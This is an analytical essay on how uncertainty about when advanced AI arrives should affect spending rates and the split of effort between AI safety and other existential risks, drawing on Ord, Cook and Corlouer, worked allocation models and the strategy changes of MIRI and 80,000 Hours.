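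Ord also thinks a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate with no work experience. It could be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still not know how to run a large company. He guesses that acquiring the missing experience could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they could not experience events that haven't happened yet.

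The argument about experience is stronger for economic change than for the alignment deadline. An AI could be very dangerous without being ready to run Apple, particularly if it is best at computer research or hacking. The argument about new ideas applies to both. Ord made that argument four months before METR reported rapid progress at Anthropic, though METR also found that people still directed the research.

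He told Wiblin he couldn't rule out AI arriving within nine months. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that informed people disagree too much for anybody to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He warns officials against treating this uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within a year or after ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

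### How fast to spend the money

A funder that doesn't know the date also has to decide how much money to keep. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this for a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety. The funder has capital M, which grows at a rate r, and spends x on research and y on influence over the people who build AI:

M′ = rM − x − y.

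Spending adds to a stock of research R and a stock of influence I, with diminishing returns. In the standard case, doubling the research budget produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Research gradually goes out of date, and half of any influence disappears in about 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

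The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AI goes well, Q, follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly when preparedness is very low, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. The funder chooses its spending to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−δt) dt,

where p(t) is the timeline and δ is a discount rate, set at 2% a year, for catastrophes that would make the work useless. This is the same averaging over dates as before, except that money left unspent in one year can still help if AI arrives in another.

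Cook and Corlouer found that the best spending rate over the rest of the 2020s was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while actual spending was at most about 3%. The best rate was highest when the median arrival date was 2030 and alignment was hard. It was about 12% with a median of 2040 and medium difficulty. They split the money roughly equally between research and influence. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule for medium difficulty raised the chance of success by 39% if the median was 2030 and by 12% if it was 2050. These gains are proportional, so a 39% gain would turn a 10% chance into about 14%.

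The best rate falls if capital grows more slowly or returns diminish faster, and it rises with the discount rate. A funder that learns six months ahead that AI is coming, and can still spend a tenth of its money, achieves 36% more than one with no warning. Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, sometimes spending only five minutes on one. When he later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. Those simulations used few samples, but they support a much smaller increase than the 35% case does.

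The paper's estimate of about $32 billion in capital for the whole effective altruism movement included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the paper came out. Excluding his money, the movement's capital had grown by only 6% or 7% a year since 2015, instead of the roughly 20% that Cook assumed. According to the paper's own tests, less capital and slower growth both make it better to save more.

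One reader of the EA Forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe was much too high. That is about 26 times the rate implied by Ord's figures, although Cook and Corlouer also meant it to cover disasters that humanity would survive. The same reader objected to a second version of the model, in which direct work peaks after AGI's most likely arrival date. The peak comes late because this version assumes that the community's capacity grows very fast, starting at 40% a year, so waiting gives it much more to spend. The late peak is a reason to doubt that growth rate.

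For present use, the model's most important omission is probably research by everybody else. Cook and Corlouer thought this was its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, since a funder matters much less if companies and governments do most of the work. The model also takes the arrival date as fixed, so it gives no credit for delaying AI. It can't compare AI safety with work on pandemics either, because every dollar in it eventually goes to AI safety.

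In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model to estimate how much a funder loses by being wrong about the date. He compared median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date, then learned that the earlier one was right, could do about 40% better by changing its spending. For the opposite mistake, the gain was about 20%. Across all the cases he tried, however, the biggest possible gain was for a funder wrongly confident of early AI when alignment was hard. Changing one's confidence by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so an organisation that already takes both dates seriously doesn't need to rewrite its plans after every new forecast.

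### Betting on an early arrival

Some people who accept that the date is very uncertain still want most effort to go to scenarios where AI arrives early. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter thought that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to target work at a world that has changed less. Work aimed at an early arrival also usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work that assumes a late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early.

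It may, however, be too late to change what happens if superintelligence arrives soon. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well. Another commenter on Ord's essay argued that short timelines make alignment less likely to succeed, so more people should try to lengthen them.

Whether this reply works depends on how preparation affects the chance of success. If returns are logarithmic, the first units of work do the most good, so another researcher is especially valuable where few others will have time to help. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, the benefit of a little more preparedness is proportional to Q(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when Q is 50%, 0.09 when Q is 10%, and about 0.01 when Q is 1%. Suppose early AI is three times as likely as late AI, and late AI has a 50% chance of going well. If early AI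 has a 10% chance, slightly better preparation does about as much expected good for either date. If early AI has only a 1% chance, the same improvement does more than eight times as much expected good for late AI as for early AI.

On this curve, the more hopeless an early arrival looks, the weaker the case for ordinary safety work aimed at it. The case for work on delay doesn't weaken in the same way, because moving the arrival from the 1% case to the 50% case would help enormously if anyone could do it. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder expecting AI soon should only occasionally save its money for a late arrival. One such case was when success was very unlikely now but would become much easier to influence after a few decades of preparation.

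An organisation that spends quickly because it expects AI early will also have little money left if AI comes late. If it earns 8.5% a year on its capital and spends 35% of it each year, it has about a fifth left after five years. If it spends 5% a year, it has slightly more than it started with.

People can also burn out. Suppose a researcher can work 40 hours a week for ten years, or 60 hours a week for two years before she is exhausted and leaves. The second plan yields 50% more work than the first if AI arrives after two years, but less than a third as much if it arrives after ten. If every hour counts equally, the harder schedule is worthwhile only if the chance of AI in two years is above 87.5%. The threshold falls to about 32% if an hour does 15 times as much good when AI comes early, the figure that follows from the 2015 medians in Cotton-Barratt's first model when the ratio of chances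 is left out. With the factor of 3 from his second model, it is 70%. The working hours are invented, but forecasters disagree enough to reach opposite answers about which schedule is better. Ord's 1 in 5 chance within five years is too low for the harder schedule at any of these thresholds, while the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to AI doing all white-collar work before 2028 is above the lowest one.

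A field can lose its reputation too. Cotton-Barratt worried that too much work on early AI would look silly if the danger didn't appear on schedule, and make it harder to get attention for AI that came later. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. But Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking silly mostly stops people from preparing for an unlikely early arrival, because their work will seem a waste of time in hindsight if it doesn't happen.

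Ord uses his own work as an example of a slower project. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first. He would regret writing the book in that case, but it keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to do the most good, as a common mistake. The 80% figure assumes that the book is equally valuable however long after it AI arrives. Ord accepts that direct work on AI safety has an extra advantage because it is more neglected now, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for these considerations.

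Ord's solution is for different people to specialise in different dates, so that the community as a whole is prepared for all of them. A group of four can't do this alone and has to look at what other people are neglecting. Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it, while governments give it far too little attention. The commenter who wanted to lengthen timelines disagreed, saying that many researchers on problems other than alignment still assume they have plenty of time. Both could be right, since alignment researchers may be planning mostly for early AI while the others plan mostly for late AI. In that case, the work most likely to be missing is non-alignment work that could produce results within a few years.

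## A worked allocation for short, medium and long timelines

An organisation can combine the estimates in one formula to see how its choice changes with when advanced AI arrives. The model below is an illustration, not a published result. It compares one more unit of work on AI, such as a researcher-year, with one more unit on all other existential risks, for arrival in 5, 20 or 80 years.

### The formula

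Humanity survives if no other catastrophe happens in the T years before advanced AI and AI then goes well. If λ is the yearly hazard from other risks and a is the risk from AI, the chance of surviving is

S = exp(−λT)(1 − a).

Let R_A be the total effort on AI and R_B the total effort on the other risks. Following the logarithmic rule that Cotton-Barratt proposed, one more unit of work cuts a risk by a fraction k/R, where k depends on how hard the problem is. A unit of AI work therefore lowers a by ak/R_A and raises S by

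exp(−λT) × a × k/R_A.

A unit of other work lowers λ by λk/R_B in every year of the wait. For such a small change, S rises by

exp(−λT) × (1 − a) × λT × k/R_B.

Dividing the first gain by the second removes k and the exponential, and leaves the value of AI work relative to other work:

a/((1 − a)λT) × R_B/R_A.

If this ratio is above 1, the next unit does more good on AI. The formula depends on four main assumptions:

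- The two risks are independent.
- The difficulty constant k is the same for both.
- The ratio of effort between them does not depend on T.
- The other risks end if AI goes well.

It also keeps a and λ the same for every arrival date and treats all work as effective immediately.

### Results for the three dates

With Ord's figures of 10% for a and 0.077% a year for λ, and AI 5 years away, the odds of an AI catastrophe are 0.111 and λT is 0.00385. The first is 28.9 times the second. If AI gets ten times as much effort as the other risks, we divide by ten to get 2.9, so the next unit of work does almost three times as much good on AI as on the other risks.

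The ratio is 0.7 if AI is 20 years away, which slightly favours other work. At 80 years it is 0.18, and the next unit does more than five times as much good elsewhere. The break-even point is about 14 years.

By then the other risks have added up to about 1.1%. On these figures, AI work is better as long as the danger before AI stays below that level. The threshold is so low that modest changes to the inputs can reverse the answer. Each row of the table differs from the basic case in one respect, except the two that use the forecasting tournament's estimates for both risks.

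| Case | AI in 5 years | AI in 20 years | AI in 80 years | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 14 years |
| AI triples the other hazard | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 5 years |
| A fifth of AI work is ready within 5 years, all of it within 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 7 and 14 years |
| Other work takes 3 years to have an effect | 7 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 17 years |
| Good AI does not end other risks, and other work protects for a century | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | none |
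| Risk from AI is 30% | 11 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 56 years |
| Risk from AI is 3.3% | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 4.5 years |
| Risk from AI starts at 50% and falls one point a year | 21 | 2.8 | 0 | 31 years |
| Tournament experts' risks | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 years |
| Superforecasters' risks | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 5 years |
| Equal effort on AI and other risks | 29 | 7 | 1.8 | 144 years |
| Returns diminish more slowly | 12 | 3 | 0.8 | 61 years |

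### The size of the risks

Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even that margin of error surprisingly precise for this subject. Changing only the AI risk by a factor of three puts the break-even point anywhere from 4.5 to 56 years. If the hazard from other risks is also wrong by a factor of three in the opposite direction, the range is 1.5 to 167 years. That covers nearly every timeline anyone in this debate expects, so Ord's estimates alone aren't enough to settle the choice.

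Part of λ also comes from dangers that nobody has identified, so nobody can work on them directly. Without Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, the relevant hazard falls to about 0.043% a year and the break-even point rises to about 26 years. Excluding such dangers makes an even bigger difference to the superforecasters' estimates, since most of their non-AI risk has no named source.

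A rise in the hazard has the opposite effect. If AI triples the hazard, the two kinds of work are about equal with a 5-year timeline, and other work is better with a longer one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also allows for a higher hazard just before superintelligence. Its two authors guessed the chance of avoiding catastrophes over roughly the next century, leaving aside an AI takeover or an extreme concentration of power. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, one author put the chance at 97%, 96% and 95% respectively, and the other at 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%.

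In the first author's figures, waiting until 2045 instead of 2027 raises the danger only from 3% to 5%. Most of the danger therefore remains even if AI arrives early. Using these guesses in place of λT gives ratios between 0.2 and 0.7, below 1 for every date. The figures include disasters that spoil the future without killing everyone, and Forethought describes the reasoning behind them as "illegible guesses". They are still a reason to doubt that danger before and after AI grows steadily with T.

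### Whether the work is ready

In the basic case, AI work looks best when AI is near. But if only a fifth of an extra unit of AI work would be ready within 5 years, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 0.6 and the next unit should go to the other risks. If the share that is ready then rises steadily to 100% at 10 years, AI work is better only when AI arrives between about 7 and 14 years from now. Too little of the work is ready if AI arrives sooner, and the other risks have had more time to cause a catastrophe if it arrives later.

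If other work also takes 3 years to have an effect, it can reduce the hazard in only the last 2 of the 5 years, which raises the ratio to about 7. With both delays, the ratio is 1.4. An organisation that expects AI within 5 years therefore needs to compare particular projects. It should estimate readiness separately for a theory of stable goals and a test of existing models, and likewise for a treaty and a stockpile of respirators.

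### What happens after AI arrives

The 5-year result changes most if we drop the assumption that good AI ends the other risks. If those risks continue at the same rate and work on them protects people for a century, λT becomes 100λ, or 7.7%, and the ratio is 0.14 regardless of when AI arrives.

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that may be needed for the view that aligned AI leads to a very long, safe and valuable future. One is that AI can remove the other existential risks and keep them away indefinitely. Bernard points out that AI might instead advance dangerous technology faster than people learn to control it. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, by a team at the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that problems are harder for AI to solve when they require political or cultural change, or when opposing sides can both use AI. Nuclear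 disarmament fits this description better than vaccine design.

The ratio of 0.14 also depends on how long the protection lasts. If AI arrives in 5 years and the other work protects people for 20 years in total, the ratio is 0.7, the same as in the basic case for AI in 20 years. Protection has to last more than about 14 years for other work to be better. A stockpile of masks may not last that long, but a change to how governments handle nuclear warnings could.

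Anyone who gives great weight to future centuries should also take the 0.14 case less seriously than its probability suggests. If the other risks continue at 7.4% a century forever, the expected future is worth about 12.5 centuries under the constant-risk formula in *High risk, low reward*. If good AI reduces them to 0.1%, it is worth about 999 centuries. If the two outcomes are equally likely, nearly all the expected value comes from the safe one, and the combined ratio for AI in 5 years is about 2.3. The ratio is still about 1 if the safe outcome has only a 10% chance. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive this century can't use this argument and should worry much more about risks that continue after AI.

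### Effort and difficulty

The tenfold difference in effort is a round number, somewhat larger than the sevenfold difference in staff between AI safety and biosecurity aimed at preventing extinction. The figure leaves out most government spending on pandemics and nuclear weapons. If enough of that spending reduces existential risk to make the two totals equal, AI work is better as long as AI arrives within 144 years. But if AI work keeps growing faster than the rest, the effort ratio will be higher for later dates.

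The break-even point also depends on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell's. With the lower exponent, a field ten times as large gets about 42% as much from the next unit, instead of 10%, and the break-even point moves from 14 to 61 years. GiveWell mostly recommends health programmes that can be repeated in many places, so its exponent is probably a poor guide to research on an unsolved problem.

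Ajeya (2025) put existential risk at 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology in *Ajeya's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, yet advised many generalists (people good at operations, writing or general analysis) to move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Ajeya thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had more straightforward work that could remove a large part of the danger.

At the middle of those ranges, the odds of an AI catastrophe are about 16 times the odds of a biological one. Adjusting for the sevenfold difference in staff reduces the advantage of AI work to about 2.3 times, so on these numbers neglect alone does not justify the advice. For the advice to hold, the next unit of biosecurity work would also have to be at least 2.3 times as effective for the same size of field and risk. That could well be true for a generalist who can organise a stockpile but has no research idea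 for AI. Ajeya did not claim expertise in biosecurity and deferred partly to a colleague on the biological estimates.

The assumption that the risks are independent also favours AI work. Ajeya noted that biological defences might help if a misaligned AI used a bioweapon. Suppose AI is 5 years away and a unit of other work cuts the non-AI risks by 1%. In the basic case, a unit of AI work cuts the risk from AI by 0.1%. If the other work also cut the risk from AI by 0.065%, the two units would do equal good. There is very little evidence about effects of that size, but they could make the other work the better choice.

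### When the date is unknown

An organisation that assigns probability to several dates should use the ratio of the expected values, not the average of the ratios, as Cotton-Barratt warned in a footnote. The two results differ greatly here.

Ord's forecast can be roughly summarised as a 30% chance that AI is 3 years away, a 40% chance that it is 12 years away and a 30% chance that it is 100 years away. In the basic case, the ratios of the gain from AI work to the gain from other work are 4.8, 1.2 and 0.14 for these dates. The correct method is to divide the weighted average gain from AI work by the weighted average gain from other work. This gives 0.42, so other work does more than twice as much good. Averaging the three ratios instead gives about 2, which wrongly favours AI work.

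More than four-fifths of the expected gain from other work comes from the 100-year case, but few projects started today will still protect anyone a century from now. If the protection lasts at most 20 years, the ratio rises to about 1.25 and AI work is slightly better. So an organisation that considers a wide range of AI arrival dates plausible needs to estimate how long the benefits of its other work will last, even if it thinks AI will probably arrive before that matters.

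### The next unit and the whole budget

A ratio above 1 is a reason to give AI the next unit, not every unit. As more people work on AI, each one adds less, while the people left on other risks each add more. The best split is the one where another unit would do equal good on either side. If moving people hardly changes a or λ, this happens when

R_A/R_B = a/((1 − a)λT).

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI and 100 work on the other risks, and each person contributes the same amount of effort. The table shows how the same 1,100 people would be split between AI and the other risks under the basic inputs.

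| AI arrives in | Value of next unit on AI, relative to other work | People on AI | People on other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.9 | 1,063 | 37 |
| 20 years | 0.7 | 966 | 134 |
| 80 years | 0.18 | 708 | 392 |

If AI is 20 years away, the next person should work on another risk, but nearly nine-tenths of all the people working on these risks should still work on AI risk. Even if AI is 80 years away, most of them should. The ratio for the next unit of effort depends on how far the current division is from the best one, so it can favour the smaller field even when the larger field should stay larger.

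Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues reached a similar result with a more detailed model in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a collapse of industry would do more good per dollar than spending on AI safety, but thought AI safety should receive more money in total. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* makes a similar comparison for foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, which could feed people after a nuclear war. One version of its model, based partly on a survey of risk researchers, gives about 84% confidence that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on these foods does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

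Denkenberger works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which prepares for such catastrophes, so other researchers should check the inputs before relying on these results. High confidence that a project is the better choice can also be misleading when it is uncertain how much the project achieves. A project with an 84% chance of being better than AI safety work could still have a lower expected value, if AI safety work does far more good in the other 16% of cases.

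## Whether one organisation should focus on a single risk

If advanced AI is 20 years away, the best split in the basic worked example is 966 people on AI and 134 on other risks. A group of four should choose its work by looking at where everyone else already works, not by copying that split, which would put about three and a half of them on AI. If 1,000 people already work on AI and 100 on other risks, the next person does only 0.7 times as much good on AI as on other risks, so all four should work on other risks. A fifth newcomer should too, since the other risks would still have only 104 people. Splitting the four evenly would do about 15% less good than putting them all on other risks.

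The four can do this because they are too few to change what the next person's work is worth. A large funder does change it, so it has to consider the best split for the whole world. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $80 million of it from one foundation. If the foundation moves all its money to AI, the field's funding falls to $20 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar in that field becomes worth five times as much, so the foundation would be giving up some very good grants.

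Small organisations can also upset the balance if they all move together. In the example, nine groups of four moving from AI would be enough to fill the shortage of people working on other risks. If thirty such groups noticed the shortage and moved in the same year, 220 people would be working on other risks, and the next person would do nearly twice as much good on AI as on those risks. So a small group needs to know what similar groups are planning, as well as where people work now.

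### The case for focus

A researcher who needs two years to learn a field, and has five years before advanced AI arrives, has three years left to use what she knows. If she has to learn two fields, she has only one year left. This is a good reason for a person to specialise, but a weaker one for an organisation, which can hire one person who knows AI and another who knows pandemics. However, if a group of four splits evenly between the two subjects, each has only two people, and there may be nobody who can spot a colleague's mistakes.

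Fixed costs favour focusing on a single risk only when they are specific to a subject, such as the cost of a laboratory, contacts among the right officials, or a manager who can tell good research from bad. General costs such as operations favour one larger organisation over two small ones, but that organisation could spread them across two risks as well as one. For example, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, had grown to 50 staff, 15 of them in operations, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. It would need most of those 15 whatever subjects the other staff covered.

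A focused organisation is also easier for donors and recruits to understand, but its reputation then depends on one set of claims. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update worried that if MIRI told everybody alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The commenter thought this could happen even if the progress wasn't real. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it is wrong, people should trust it less and trust the organisations that were right more. That seems the honest policy, but an organisation that works on only one risk would still have no other work to rely on if it lost credibility.

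A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would to do it. Suppose group A can write ten useful papers a year on AI or two on pandemics, while group B can write twelve on AI or eight on pandemics. B is better at both, but A gives up five AI papers for each pandemic paper, while B gives up only one and a half. If the world needs some of each, A should write about AI and B about pandemics. This depends on B actually working on pandemics. If B also chooses AI, A should switch to pandemics only if a pandemic paper is worth more than five AI papers, which could be true if almost no one else is working on pandemics.

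An organisation's comparative advantage depends partly on whom it has already hired, so arguing from comparative advantage can keep people doing what they did before. When MIRI changed its strategy in 2024, a reader of its announcement on the EA Forum wondered whether its staff could adapt. MIRI had probably chosen many of them for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment, and policy work needs other skills.

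Different kinds of projects are also hard to manage together. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that projects which expect some tangible result in the short or medium term are more accountable and more likely to succeed. A manager responsible for both a stockpile of respirators and a theory of stable goals can count the respirators, but has to take the theory partly on trust. She may favour whatever she can count, or excuse the theorists from any test. Concentrating on AI doesn't solve this, because a theory of stable goals and a campaign for a treaty are just as hard to compare. Limiting the organisation to one kind of work would help her more than limiting it to one risk.

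### The case for breadth

A small organisation that wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe doesn't have an investor's reason to diversify. The two are often compared, but an investor buys many different shares because losing all her money would hurt her more than doubling it would help. Suppose a project on AI removes ten millionths of the risk if the organisation's view of AI is right, which has a 60% chance, and nothing if it's wrong. A project on pandemics removes four millionths either way. The AI project removes six millionths on average, while splitting effort equally between the two removes five. Splitting makes it less likely that the organisation achieves nothing, but it does less good on average, so it's worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit.

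One possible benefit of covering several risks is protection against errors that many organisations share. When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, it cited Metaculus forecasts, an analysis of AI scaling by the research group Epoch, and the views of people inside AI companies. Many others in the field rely on the same sources. If those sources are wrong, everyone who trusted them will have too many people on AI at once. But a group of four can't correct this by moving two of its members to other risks. It would help more by making its own estimate from different evidence and acting on the result. Shared errors are therefore a much stronger reason for organisations to differ from one another than for each of them to cover several risks.

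Bias is harder to deal with, because people who have spent years on a risk have careers and friendships that depend on its being important. In 2010 multifoliaterose told readers that anyone who had come to favour AI without carefully considering the alternatives should assume they were biased towards it. Karnofsky, in the same discussion on GiveWell's blog, was bothered that most arguments for working on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the projects and the staff. This suggests asking an organisation what facts would make it leave its cause, since one that can't name any probably isn't relying on facts.

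Staff at a broad organisation have biases too, since the biosecurity team will want to defend its share of the budget. But some of them have a reason to object when colleagues exaggerate the danger from AI. A focused organisation has to look for critics outside. MIRI took advice from more than 20 outsiders before it settled its plans for 2013, though advisers an organisation chooses itself may be too sympathetic.

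Knowledge can also carry over between risks. Rockwell, a commenter on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025), argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours mostly agreed, and added that those experts should know how short timelines could affect their work. This is a good argument for having such experts, but it doesn't show that an AI group has to employ them, since the group could ask a virologist for advice when needed.

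Another argument is that a broad organisation can change course more easily. Suppose a group of four keeps one member on pandemics in case it later switches to them, although she would do more good on AI. If this wastes 30% of her effort, the group loses 1.5 years of work over five years. If the group does switch, her knowledge saves each of her three colleagues a year of learning, or three years in total. Keeping her on pandemics is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of switching is above 50%. These figures are invented, but a group that thinks a switch is more likely than not should probably do more than assign one person to the other risk.

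An organisation's flexibility may depend more on the conditions donors attach to their money than on how many subjects it covers. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it wanted to be able to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively. Rethink Priorities, which works on many causes, also values unrestricted donations most. A broad organisation whose grants all come with conditions may be less able to move its staff to new work than a focused one that can spend as it likes.

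Multifoliaterose concluded in 2010 that it would be better to gather information about all the existential risks before choosing one. If a group spends the first six months of a five-year programme on this study, the study has to make the remaining work at least 11% more valuable to make up for the lost time. A study that might reveal a risk where the group can do twice as much good needs a greater than 11% chance of doing so.

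The case for studying the risks first was stronger in 2010 than it is now. Nobody had published a comparison that the Singularity Institute's critics could check, so even a rough one might have changed minds, and every other organisation could have used it. Today many people have made estimates, and they still disagree after months of argument. A new group would probably learn more from spending a few weeks comparing particular projects than from another general survey of the risks.

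### Karnofsky's worldview diversification

In a 2016 essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky made a different case for breadth. He proposed worldview diversification, which means putting significant money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. By a worldview he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may favour work on existential risk, while someone who doubts that anybody can usefully influence the distant future may favour global health. Someone else may think that the suffering of farm animals matters most.

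His main reason was diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy had enough money to transform several fields, and he didn't want it to give up that chance by putting everything into one. He also thought that staff who knew several subjects would make it easier to change direction later, and that a broad funder could influence more kinds of donors.

A simple calculation shows why size matters so much to this argument. Suppose a funder has M dollars and gives one worldview a probability p of being right and another a probability of 1 − p. Nobody else is funding either cause, the stakes are equal, and returns are logarithmic. If the funder gives x to the first cause, it wants to maximise

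p ln x + (1 − p) ln(M − x).

An extra dollar does equal expected good in either cause when p/x = (1 − p)/(M − x), which gives x = pM. A funder that is 60% confident in the first worldview should therefore give 60% of the money to the cause that worldview favours. But if other people already give $100 million to each cause, a small donor with $1 million and the same 60% confidence should give everything to that cause. Her first dollar does 1.5 times as much expected good there as in the other cause, and her last dollar does nearly as well.

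The result also depends on the stakes being equal. If the first worldview implies that its cause matters a thousand times more, the same calculation gives it 99.9% of the money. Diminishing returns alone would not then justify giving the other worldview a substantial share. There are still good reasons to do so, since people can claim enormous stakes for almost anything.

Karnofsky's proposal bears more on whether to work on existential risk at all than on how to choose between AI and pandemics, because people who work on either to prevent extinction usually share a worldview. Whether to work on existential risk came up in the discussion of 80,000 Hours' decision. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full time, thought that putting existential risk first seemed to require a strong concern for the far future, and that central organisations shouldn't commit themselves entirely to a view so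 open to doubt. Robi Rahman replied that extinction would also kill everyone alive now, which is reason enough to worry. Michael Dickens answered that this makes extinction a serious problem, but that preventing it isn't necessarily the best use of money, because work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term.

### MIRI's two changes of direction

Organisations' own documents show what their staff believed and why they made their choices, but not which choice reduced existential risk most, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The table lists six choices relevant to the argument.

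| Organisation | Choice | Short timelines a stated reason? | Published money figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2013 | Research only | No | $115,000 winter fundraising target |
| MIRI, 2024 | Policy and communication ahead of research | Partly | $5.6 million projected spending, 2024 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Many risks | No | – |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | AGI | Yes | $10.4 million costs, 2024 |
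| Open Philanthropy, since 2016 | Several causes, including AI and biosecurity | No | About $1 billion expected for AI safety, 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Several causes | No | $7.5 million core budget, 2026 |

The Singularity Institute had already chosen AI before 2013, so when it narrowed its focus, it was choosing among kinds of work. Until then it did research, taught people to reason better, and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Institute told supporters that it had spent 12 years largely on building a movement, and that there were now enough qualified people to hire as researchers, if it could afford them. The new Center for Applied Rationality took over the teaching, and Singularity University bought the Summit. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), most of the money from the sale went into a fund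 for Friendly AI researchers, so the Institute still needed donations for its daily costs.

The Institute, newly renamed MIRI, explained the change mostly by comparative advantage and marginal value (MIRI 2013). It cut back on outreach because it wasn't sure that more would help, and because groups at Oxford and Cambridge were starting the same work with a prestige it couldn't match. Within research, it preferred the mathematics of Friendly AI to strategy because few people could do good strategic research, while a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting any view about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on one draft within hours. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI could test which kinds of collaboration worked before hiring anyone.

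Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of a meeting that October between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser and two critics. Yudkowsky argued that MIRI should do technical research because civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem. Muehlhauser added that he expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to build safe systems, and that other groups were now doing much of what MIRI used to do. Neither gave short timelines as a reason, and when Yudkowsky described a project that was about to destroy the world, he placed it 30 years ahead.

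The critics at the meeting doubted that MIRI had chosen the right focus. Jacob Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that developers had to design an AI for safety from the beginning. He thought that doing more technical safety research would let people apply it later in development. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was sceptical that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its components. Today's leading models are mostly made of such components, so the disagreement still matters. If critics are right about one kind of research, an organisation that does only that kind loses more than one that does several.

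According to MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024), MIRI turned to policy and communication in 2024 because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. Their pessimism was partly about timelines, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. Their hope had more to do with the public response. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and senators were asking experts for their probability of doom. Without this interest from outside the field, short timelines would have given MIRI much less reason to choose policy.

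MIRI (2024) reported spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Its first formal fundraiser in six years then raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. At the rate MIRI expected to spend in 2025, the combined $16.3 million would last almost two and a half years. The donations show that donors found the plan persuasive, but not that it works.

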